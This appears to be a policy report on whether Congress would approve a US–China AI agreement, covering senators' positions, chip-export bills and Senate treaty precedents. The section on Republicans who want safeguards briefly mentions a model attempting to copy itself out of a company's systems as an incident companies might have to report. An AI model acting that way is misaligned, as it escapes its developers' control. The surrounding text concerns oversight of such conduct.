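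The courts would probably stay out of the dispute, as a federal appeals court did over NAFTA. An AI company that broke the cap would also gain little by arguing that the agreement should have been a treaty. Congress can regulate large training runs under its power over commerce with or without an agreement, so the cap would normally remain valid even if a court rejected the agreement's form. The company would have a better argument if Congress had written the cap to apply only while the agreement was in force.

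## Where members of Congress stand on AI regulation, China and an agreement

Even with a united Democratic caucus, an AI agreement will need four Republican senators in 2027 to pass as an act, or 11 to pass as a treaty. Members have not yet voted on one, but they have signed letters about it, sponsored bills on AI chips and voted on whether states may regulate AI. Judging by those records, they fall into five rough groups:

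- Democrats who want an agreement with China
- members of both parties whose priority is to keep advanced chips out of China
- Republicans who want safeguards on AI
- Republicans who oppose regulating it
- Republicans who follow the president

Some members belong to two or three of these groups, so the same senator might support one promise in an agreement and oppose another.

### Democrats who want an agreement with China

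On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. They wanted the talks to cover testing standards, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and technical ways to verify compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on verifiable nuclear limits despite their differences.

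These requests overlap with much of the example agreement, and a mutual pause would go further than its compute cap. But the signers made up just over a third of the 47-member Democratic caucus. Senators who did not sign may still support an agreement, but not all of them can be counted on. Chris Van Hollen, who led the letter, later lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer. Schumer spent the week of Xi's visit pressing for tighter chip controls.

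Five days before the senators' letter, 29 House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs sent a more modest one to the secretaries of state and the treasury. No Republican signed either letter, and one of the 29, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is the delegate for Washington, DC, and cannot vote on final passage of a bill. The House members called for a sustained dialogue with China to agree on shared standards and red lines, set up a crisis channel, limit the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and promote contact between researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). The administration announced a dialogue and an incident channel the following week, so these members already have part of what they wanted without a vote.

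Other Democrats care more about the US lead over China. In August 2026 Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff complained about the sudden export-control order against Anthropic. They called for a statutory framework for evaluating frontier models, partly because unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Senators with that concern could vote for compulsory testing and still reject a cap that slowed American companies.

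### The chip-export bills

Many more members want to deny China advanced chips. Their bills respond to a change in Trump's policy that *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes. In April 2025 the administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits. It reversed the ban a few months later, and in December it said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Officials argued that China would otherwise build up its own chip industry, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

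Members of both parties proposed bills to restrict these sales:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main rule | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks (R) | Chipmakers must offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill, but dropped from the final version |
| SAFE CHIPS Act | Pete Ricketts (R), Chris Coons (D) | For 30 months, officials must refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy | Introduced in December 2025; not in the current defence package |
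| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (R) in the House; Banks (R) in the Senate | Ban on selling China the most advanced chips; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for the next tier | House committee approved it 42–2; leaders agreed to add it to the defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (R) in the Senate | Location tracking or monitoring of exported chips | House committee approved a similar version 42–0; leaders agreed to add it to the defence package |
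| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R), with Schumer (D) | Allies must match US controls on chipmaking equipment, or the US will apply its own to their companies | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence package |

Supporters have tried to pass these rules through the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. Negotiators removed GAIN AI from the bill in 2025 after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. In 2026 the three remaining bills got further. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans had agreed by September to include Cotton's and Ricketts's bills. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last permission the leaders needed to add all three. The final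 text was not yet public, and neither house had voted on it.

Not every conservative welcomed this. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) argued for leaving such rules out of the defence bill to avoid harming the chip industry.

### What the bills would take out of a negotiation

If the three bills become law, Trump will have less to offer China in return for limits on AI. The version of AI OVERWATCH in the defence package would reportedly bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. During that time the president could not offer them in exchange for a compute cap unless Congress changed the law. The MATCH Act would similarly restrict the chipmaking equipment he could offer.

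The president would keep more freedom over the H200. Officials would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress could try to block it by joint resolution, which he could veto. Khawam notes that Congress has tried to block arms sales this way about 300 times under a similar law and has never succeeded. Notification would still force the administration to defend each sale publicly.

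Many Democrats want to keep chips out of negotiations with China for this reason. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, 12 senators led by Schumer and Catherine Cortez Masto signed a letter, published by Senate Democrats, urging him not to trade away security for a deal. After he suspended the affiliates rule at the meeting, 10 Democrats asked him to stop using export controls "as a bargaining chip", according to Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025).

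Ben Ray Luján signed both the October 2025 letter and the September 2026 letter asking for an AI agreement. Elizabeth Warren also signed the 2026 letter and supports all three chip bills. These positions are consistent, because a senator can want rules on how both countries develop AI and still refuse to offer China chips in exchange. But China may expect that concession. Beijing has already condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

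The bills would not prevent most of the example agreement, including incident alerts, shared testing and a promise of human control. The Chip Security Act could help enforce a compute cap, because inspectors need to know where the chips are. The promise to deny chips to countries outside the agreement is politically harder than it looks, because members who vote for these bills want to deny chips to China, which would be inside the agreement. They might accept the promise if it gave China no new access to American chips, but their votes on the bills do not commit them to it.

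### Republicans who want safeguards

In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the administration that it is unresolved whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He asked what companies should have to report to the government, including attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company's systems, and what should happen if a company refused to cooperate voluntarily.

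Banks nevertheless rejects an arms-control agreement with China. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a long record of breaking its commitments, that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and that adversaries have often cheated even on nuclear agreements. But he thinks the United States should discuss narrower policies with China, even if China might cheat, as long as they would be worth adopting alone.

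Incident alerts could pass this test if each warning revealed little and US officials wanted the information from companies anyway. Human control of nuclear launches would pass easily, since it is already US policy. A compute cap would almost certainly fail. Banks writes that the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, and a cap might prevent that. He would also probably oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

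Josh Hawley of Missouri wants stronger domestic rules than most Democrats have proposed. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to put their systems through a federal testing programme before release, and fine those that did not comply at least $1 million a day. But earlier that year Hawley had introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China, partly by banning joint research. He could plausibly vote for the domestic part of a shared-testing promise and against the part that involves China.

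The same division appears among conservative analysts. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Harding (2026) opposes selling China more advanced chips and advises scepticism about AI guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. Van Hollen's group also wants verification. But verifying a cap would probably require monitoring American data centres too, and many Republicans who demand proof of Chinese compliance would dislike that.

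### Republicans who oppose regulation, and the fight over state laws

Ted Cruz of Texas is the most prominent Senate Republican who wants less AI regulation. In 2025 he proposed letting companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hampered their AI products. He also led the Senate effort to stop states from regulating AI, which led to the clearest recorded vote on AI rules so far.

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. To fit the Senate's budget rules, Cruz rewrote the measure so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with him and then abandoned the compromise. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the measure. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

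The vote makes Republicans look more united against the moratorium than they were. Cruz voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, and other supporters probably did the same. But several Republicans did object to it, some because they wanted to protect children or artists from AI and others because they thought the federal government should not overrule the states. They joined Democrats such as Maria Cantwell, whom the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff credit with halting the moratorium.

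Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the defence bill late in 2025, but opposition from both parties kept it out. In December, Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to block those laws.

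The dispute shows that a large group of Republicans will resist the White House and the technology industry on AI, but not that they would vote for national limits. A senator who thinks Tennessee should be free to protect its musicians may still oppose a federal cap on training. The dispute could still give negotiators something to trade. A bill to carry out an AI agreement would create national rules, and Republicans like Cruz might ask that it override state laws in return for their votes. Many Democrats would consider that too large a concession, especially if the national rules covered only the largest models.

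Polling suggests that Republican voters are more open to AI rules than some of their senators. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty per cent, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". However, the question did not mention China. Opponents of an agreement would ask voters whether America should slow down while China might be cheating, and the answers could be very different. The survey also predates the incidents and negotiations of 2026.

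### How far Republicans follow the president

In 2025 most Republican critics of China avoided confronting Trump over chips. When Democrats tried to make Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testify about sales to China, no Republican joined them, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. Banks was sponsoring GAIN AI at the time, but his spokesperson told Axios that he "trusts the president's judgment". Banks therefore belongs to three of the five groups, because he wants to restrict chips, wants safeguards, and has deferred to Trump.

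Republicans became more willing to oppose the White House in 2026. All but a few members of the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for AI OVERWATCH in January, even though the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, had endorsed a description of it as an attack on presidential authority. On 3 December Huang finally testified before the Senate Banking Committee, after reports that Nvidia chips had reached China and that he had an affair with a woman suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Senators from both parties attacked him. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Trump wrote during the hearing that Huang should be allowed to get on with his work if investigators found nothing important. The committee then authorised a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he failed to appear later in the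 month. Tillis, a Republican, proposed it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

These Republicans defied the administration because they wanted a harder line on China. Opposing an agreement that Trump had personally negotiated would be a different matter, and so would supporting one that their own voters saw as soft on China.

### Can a Republican president bring Republican senators along?

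According to the usual "only Nixon could go to China" argument, voters and legislators trust a hawk who makes peace with an adversary more than they trust a dove. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that a dovish president can also win approval for an arms control agreement, but has to make more concessions to sceptical legislators, such as higher military spending. They call these extra concessions the "ratification premium".

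Two nuclear treaties illustrate the difference. In 1988 the Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. In 2010 it approved Barack Obama's New START treaty with Russia by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. To win Republican support, Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. The treaties differed in other ways, so the presidents' reputations cannot explain the whole gap between the votes.

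Trump is a Republican, but on AI he may not count as a hawk. He has allowed China to buy chips that members of his own party want to withhold, and he suspended the affiliates rule in a deal with Xi. The senators whose votes he needs could therefore demand extra concessions from him too. They would probably ask for tougher chip controls, most obviously the three bills in the defence package. Congress may pass those bills first, and he would then have to offer something else.

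Arms control is only a partial guide here. Obama could win Republican votes with spending that Russia disliked but could tolerate. If Trump offered Republicans chip controls, those would directly restrict China, and each vote he gained might make China less willing to sign. He could offer money for military AI instead, but that would give China more reason to doubt that the United States meant to restrain itself.

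Trump would also need Democrats, who will hold most of the votes. Some who want an agreement in principle may distrust one he negotiates. At the Huang hearing, Warren promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and said that Huang and his friends in the Trump administration stood to make a lot of money from "selling out" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

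### The 2027 committee chairs and the missing votes

Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both houses. If they promote the senior Democrat on each committee, as they usually do, Meeks will chair House Foreign Affairs, Warren will chair Senate Banking, Cantwell will chair Senate Commerce and Warner will chair Senate Intelligence. Meeks, Warren and Cantwell have all asked for talks or an agreement with China. Meeks and Warren would also lead the two committees that would receive notice of chip sales under the version of AI OVERWATCH that the House committee approved.

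The Senate Foreign Relations Committee matters most for a treaty, because a chair who opposes one can leave it in committee. Its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, is retiring, and Coons is next in line. In 2025 he sponsored a resolution with Cotton and two other senators on keeping advanced chips from China, and said that American prosperity and safety depend on winning the AI race (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*). After the May 2026 summit, he also signed a statement that called dialogue with China important (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*). He would probably give a hearing to a treaty on incidents or nuclear launches, but a cap on American AI training would be much harder to reconcile with his record.

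Which Republicans could supply the missing votes depends on what the United States promises. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents could attract Banks and Hawley, whose terms run until 2031. Supporters would need two more Republicans to end debate, and might find them among those who objected to overriding state laws. Tillis will not be one of them, because he leaves the Senate in January.

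A larger group of senators could support a promise about chips, including Dave McCormick, Scott and Roger Wicker, the Armed Services chair, who agreed to put Cotton's bill in the defence package. They might supply the 11 votes for a treaty, but only if the agreement did not give China more access to American chips.

The compute cap has no obvious Republican supporters. Banks's reasons for rejecting it would appeal to most of the members who want chip controls, and Republicans like Cruz oppose far milder rules. The votes would have to come mainly from Republicans willing to follow Trump, and he would need to persuade them that China had accepted the same limit and that the United States could verify that China was complying.

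## How the Senate has treated science, space and technology treaties

The Senate has never voted on a treaty about AI, but it has voted on many that restrict or share other technologies. This table lists eight treaties. Seven reached a vote, and the Senate approved six of them. The eighth, the Moon Agreement, never went to the Senate because no president signed it.

| Treaty | Years from signature to vote | Result | Main supporters | Main objection |
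|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 0.2 | Approved 88–0, April 1967 | Johnson administration, military chiefs | The US might not detect a weapon in orbit |
| Moon Agreement | Never signed | No vote | Some diplomats and lawyers | Could hand control of space mining to an international body |
| Montreal Protocol | 0.5 | Approved 83–0, March 1988 | Reagan administration, chemical makers | Cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals |
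| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4.3 | Approved 74–26, April 1997 | Clinton administration, chemical industry | Cheating, and inspections of private plants |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 3.1 | Rejected 48–51, October 1999 | Clinton administration, most Democrats | Small tests might escape detection; US warheads might become unreliable |
| Budapest Cybercrime Convention | 4.7 | Approved without a roll call, August 2006 | Bush administration, software companies | US help for foreign investigations of acts that are legal in America |
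| Marrakesh Treaty | 4.7 | Approved without a roll call, June 2018 | Blind people's groups, libraries, publishers | Early fears of weaker copyright |
| Kigali Amendment | 5.9, from adoption | Approved 69–27, September 2022 | Coolant makers, business groups, Democrats | Cost to consumers, and lenient terms for China |

The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provides for an international system to govern mining there. The L5 Society, a small group that wanted people to settle in space, lobbied against it, and the Carter administration dropped the idea of signing.

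The Marrakesh Treaty lets countries exchange books in formats that blind people can read. It required small changes to US copyright law, and the Senate passed the bill making them the same day it approved the treaty. The Budapest convention, which helps police obtain electronic evidence abroad, required no new statute.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. In September 1996, the Clinton administration had to ask the Senate to call off its vote on the treaty two days before it was due, even though approval had looked easy. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations had negotiated the treaty, and Bush had signed it in January 1993. Tucker points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Congress had ordered the destruction of the main US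 stockpile in 1985, so the United States was mostly asking other countries to follow its example.

*An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008), a conference paper comparing this treaty with the test ban, blames a complacent White House and the approaching election. Clinton's officials made little effort, while Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, organised opponents. Then Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, who had previously supported the treaty, wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, expressing doubts, and moderate Republicans began to withdraw their support.

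The opponents also had serious arguments. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Spring (1996) called the treaty unverifiable, unenforceable and a burden to business. In a floor speech in the Congressional Record, one opponent cited four former defence secretaries who opposed the treaty, and complained that it was not global. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed.

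Clinton tried much harder in 1997. He called for approval in his State of the Union address, and his officials and the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied individual senators. The association's members accepted inspections partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. Richard Lugar, a Republican respected on arms control, worked to persuade undecided colleagues. Supporters also had a deadline, because the treaty would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. Lott and Dole decided to support the treaty, and on 24 April the Senate approved it with 29 Republican votes.

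The Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* describes as almost as long as the treaty. It dropped five others that would have stopped Clinton from ratifying. One of the 28 capped the regular US contribution to the inspection organisation at $25 million a year, adjustable for inflation. Another required the president to withhold half the contribution if an employee leaked American business secrets and the organisation refused to waive that person's immunity. A third prohibited sending samples from US sites to foreign laboratories.

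Congress turned some of these conditions into law in October 1998. The act requires officials to ask a plant's owner for consent before an inspection, and the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if their sworn statement meets certain requirements. One is that the site has had no more than one routine inspection so far that year, although this does not apply to plants handling the most dangerous chemicals. For some less dangerous groups of chemicals, the act allows only 20 routine inspections a year nationwide.

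A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause if the owner objects. The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives members no such right, so critics argue that the act lets the United States violate it. This has not been tested, because no country appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection.

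The act is the closest model for an American law on inspecting private data centres, and it shows that Congress can let foreign inspectors into private businesses without abandoning warrants. But it excludes research data from inspections unless the convention requires access. Inspectors at an AI company may need to see that data, since a training run is research. A ban on sending samples abroad would similarly stop inspectors from taking training records to a foreign laboratory. China would probably demand the same exclusions for its own companies.

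The law also came late. The convention bound the United States from April 1997, but inspectors did not begin visiting American commercial plants until 2000. If inspections under an AI agreement were delayed by three years, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Helms refused to advance it until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms wanted to defeat, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In 1999 the Democrat Byron Dorgan threatened to stay on the Senate floor until the treaty got a vote. According to Bower, Dorgan did not know that the Republican Jon Kyl had spent months quietly gathering votes against it.

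Lott then offered Democrats a vote within two weeks. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, called the handling of the treaty "irresponsible and dangerous" but accepted the offer. Once Democrats saw that they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote. Sixty-two senators from both parties signed a letter asking for a delay, but the negotiations collapsed on the final day. The USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reports that only four Republicans voted for the treaty. It was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

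The dispute over verification was about very small explosions. The treaty provided for more than 300 monitoring stations and on-site inspections. Opponents argued that a country could still hide a test of less than about a kiloton, especially by setting it off in a large underground cavity that muffled the shock. They added that a cheating country's friends might block an inspection, which would need 30 votes on a 51-member council. Supporters replied that tests small enough to hide would be of little use to a country developing new weapons, and that the United States would detect more with the treaty's stations and inspectors than without them. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* lists the loss of those benefits among the harmful effects of the vote. The supporters' case grew stronger in 2006, when the network detected North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than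 a kiloton.

The other objection, which better monitoring would not have answered, was that the United States might need to test its weapons again. It had not tested one since 1992, and its laboratories were checking old warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Many Republicans, including Lugar, doubted that these methods would work for decades and wanted to keep the option of testing. A commentary by opponents in the Congressional Record (1999) called his decision to oppose the treaty the "kiss-of-death", because nobody could imagine two-thirds of the Senate voting for it without him.

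Bower puts more weight on partisanship, noting that the Senate had tried Clinton on impeachment charges earlier that year. Some Republicans surely enjoyed defeating him, but personal dislike is a poor explanation for Lugar's opposition, since Lugar had helped Clinton win the chemical weapons vote two years before.

### Why 21 Republicans voted for Kigali

The Montreal Protocol made manufacturers replace chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut the use of HFCs. The Senate approved this amendment in September 2022, weeks after every Republican senator voted against President Biden's main climate bill.

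In December 2020, before the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85 per cent cut in HFCs by 2036. Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the environment committee, told the Senate that the amendment covers a nearly identical list of chemicals on the same schedule (Capito, 2022, *Treaty Document No. 117-1*). She stressed that it would give regulators no new powers, and voted for it.

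American companies also stood to gain. *Why Republicans support Kigali* (Chemnick, 2022) explains that they had developed and patented many of the replacement coolants, and would have faced export barriers from 2033 if the United States had not joined. Manufacturers had spent years lobbying their home-state senators, and the US Chamber of Commerce announced that it would count the vote in its ratings of senators' support for business. John Kennedy, the Republican who led on the 2020 act, represents Louisiana, where three towns have plants that could make the new coolants. His office's *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage* (2022) presents the vote as a blow to China's economic rise and says the amendment will keep China from dumping outdated products on the American market.

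Opponents also cited China. Americans for Prosperity's *afp statement on the passage of the kigali amendment* called the measure a tax on air conditioning that gave China an unfair advantage, because the protocol treats China as a developing country. Two Republicans, Dan Sullivan and Mike Lee, proposed a declaration that China is not a developing country, and a condition that the secretary of state formally ask the protocol's members to change its status. The Senate adopted their proposal 96 to 0. All 27 senators who then voted against the Kigali Amendment, including Sullivan and Lee, had supported the proposal. It may have reassured some of the 21 Republicans who voted for the amendment.

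Senators can attach a condition criticising China to a multilateral treaty without ending the deal, but such a condition could end an agreement between only the United States and China. Several Republicans who matter for AI policy voted against the Kigali Amendment, including Tom Cotton, Josh Hawley, Ted Cruz and Tim Scott. Roger Wicker voted for it.

### Space projects that needed no treaty vote

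The International Space Station is the largest scientific project the United States shares with other governments. Fifteen governments signed the agreement for it in 1998. The United States treats it as an executive agreement, and it never went to the Senate as a treaty. The 1958 act that created NASA refers to cooperation under agreements made with the Senate's consent, but President Eisenhower said when he signed it that he did not read this as ruling out less formal arrangements, and presidents have followed his reading ever since.

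Congress kept its influence through the budget. In 1993 the House came within one vote of cancelling the space station, and the 1998 agreement makes each partner's duties depend on its available funds. A joint body for testing AI models could start the same way if companies volunteered their models, but its budget would be at risk every year.

The Artemis Accords of 2020 are nonbinding principles for exploring the Moon. Eight countries signed at first, and more than 60 have now signed, but China has not. The accords support the American view that companies may extract resources in space, the issue that kept the United States out of the Moon Agreement. They show how quickly the United States can gather willing partners without a Senate vote, but they don't commit any country to give up anything valuable.

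### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States has already signed one binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted it in May 2024 after two years of drafting. The United States was one of 11 non-members that took part, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty requires governments to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap training or provide for inspections.

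The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, the United States has not ratified it. Only the European Union has done so, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, so it does not appear to be in force. Neither Biden nor Trump seems to have sent it to the Senate.

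Existing American law might cover much of the convention, because each country can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while the European Union will rely on its own AI Act. The Budapest convention, which also came from the Council of Europe, took almost five years to reach a Senate vote, so the delay so far is not unusual. But nobody in Washington seems to be pressing for ratification, and American companies would lose little if the United States never ratified.

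### What the record can predict

The Senate's decisions fit well with industry support. It approved the Montreal Protocol, the chemical weapons treaty and Kigali, which companies wanted, and rejected the test ban, which no major industry needed. It also helps if the United States is already doing what a treaty requires, but this was not enough for the test ban because senators would accept a pause in testing but not a permanent ban.

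Doubts about verification did not stop the Outer Space Treaty or the chemical weapons treaty. They probably mattered more for the test ban because the United States might have fallen behind if another country tested in secret while American laboratories could not. The United States had decided to destroy its chemical weapons anyway, so foreign cheating would not have made joining that treaty much more harmful to it. A compute cap, unlike incident alerts, would carry a similar risk of falling behind a country that cheated. The cap would also restrain a powerful industry.

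The chemical weapons treaty provides the best evidence on timing because its text was the same in both attempts to win Senate approval. It faced likely defeat the first time, but seven months later, after an election and a serious White House campaign, it received 74 votes. New conditions attached to the Senate's approval also helped, so the campaign was only part of the reason.

None of this gives a reliable probability that the Senate would approve an AI treaty. Even if the seven votes were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the approval rate would run from about 42 per cent to over 99 per cent. They are not random, because presidents tend to submit treaties they expect the Senate to approve. Adding the Law of the Sea and disability conventions, which the Senate has not approved, would make the record look worse. None of the seven was an agreement with China alone. The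 usual wait of three to six years is also an unreliable guide, since the Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty and New START within nine months of signature.

The cases are more useful for deciding whether to seek a domestic law or a treaty first. Congress passed the HFC law 21 months before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, and by then the treaty required nothing new of American companies. Supporters of an AI agreement could likewise start with a domestic law on incident reporting, which Congress might want for domestic reasons. A compute cap would be much harder to pass first, since few members would vote to restrict American companies before China had promised to restrict its own.

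## Objections that an AI agreement would surrender US sovereignty

Some senators may oppose an AI agreement because they think it would weaken US sovereignty, meaning the right of Americans to govern themselves under their own Constitution. This objection helped keep the United States from joining two UN conventions, one on the law of the sea and one on the rights of disabled people. The Trump administration now raises the same objection to international rules on AI.

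Opponents usually claim that foreign bodies would make rules for Americans, that constitutional rights would give way, that rivals would cheat while the United States complied, and that voters would lose control of the commitment. International lawyers' general reply is that states exercise their sovereignty when they make binding promises. An international court held this in 1923, in a case about a ship that Germany had refused to let through the Kiel Canal. The ruling shows that a binding promise does not in itself surrender sovereignty, but it does not settle who should enforce the promise or how.

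### Rules made by foreign bodies

When the Senate debated the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2012, Senator Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma objected to the "unelected United Nations bureaucratic body" that would oversee it, according to the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012). That body is a committee of 18 experts that reviews reports from member countries and makes recommendations. Mike Lee of Utah added that such committees often go beyond their subject, as when the one on racial discrimination criticised US detention policy at Guantánamo Bay. The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin argues more broadly that constitutional government depends on sovereign states, because citizens can hold lawmakers to account only in such states.

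John Kerry, who led the convention's supporters, replied that the committee's recommendations had no legal force and that no amendment would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Inhofe accepted the point about amendments, but thought officials could still change the convention's meaning by "clarifying" it. Lee feared that American judges would use its standards in their rulings. His fear has some basis, since the Supreme Court cited the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), when it ended the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. But the United States had never ratified that convention, so staying out of a treaty doesn't keep judges from citing it.

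Kerry's reply would be less convincing for an agreement like the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let a technical body temporarily change the compute thresholds on its own. The United States could then be in breach until it updated its own law. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. ThePrint reports that Xi said the organization could set governance rules and that Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai.

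### Constitutional rights

Leaders of 40 conservative and religious organisations wrote to senators in November 2012 that the disability convention would override parents' right to direct their children's education. They also cited the case of Carol Anne Bond, whom federal prosecutors had charged under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention after she tried to poison her husband's lover. They argued that her case showed a treaty could subject private individuals to federal law on matters that had belonged to the states.

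Their concern goes back to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court let Congress carry out a treaty with a law that it might otherwise have had no power to pass. Ted Cruz argued in a 2014 essay for the *Harvard Law Review Forum* that presidents should not be able to expand federal power through treaties. Later that year the Supreme Court ruled for Bond, but only because it read the chemical weapons act as not covering such a local crime, and it left the 1920 ruling in place. C-Fam, a Catholic advocacy group that signed the 2012 letter, therefore argues in *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* that the danger remains.

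This dispute about state and federal power matters little for an AI agreement, because Congress can already regulate large training runs as commerce. The Constitution would still limit inspections, whatever the agreement required, so the more serious difficulty is that the United States might promise China inspections that American judges then forbid.

The Senate's standard answer to the sovereignty objection is a reservation saying that the treaty requires nothing the US Constitution prohibits. It added one when it consented to the Genocide Convention in 1986. Several European governments objected that a country should not use its domestic law to limit its treaty duties. China might accept such a reservation in an AI agreement only if it could have the same one for its own constitution, which the Communist Party can change much more easily than the United States can amend its own.

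### Cheating by rivals

Jon Kyl of Arizona told the Senate in 2012 that countries like China join international agreements to "gain the reputation for doing good things" without doing them (Bangor Daily News, *Senate GOP rejects international treaty to protect disabled*, 2012). Jim Banks now says much the same about AI agreements. Their strongest argument is that the American and Chinese political systems differ. Employees, journalists and courts could expose an American company that broke a compute cap, while the Chinese government could order a laboratory to train a model in secret and punish anyone who revealed it.

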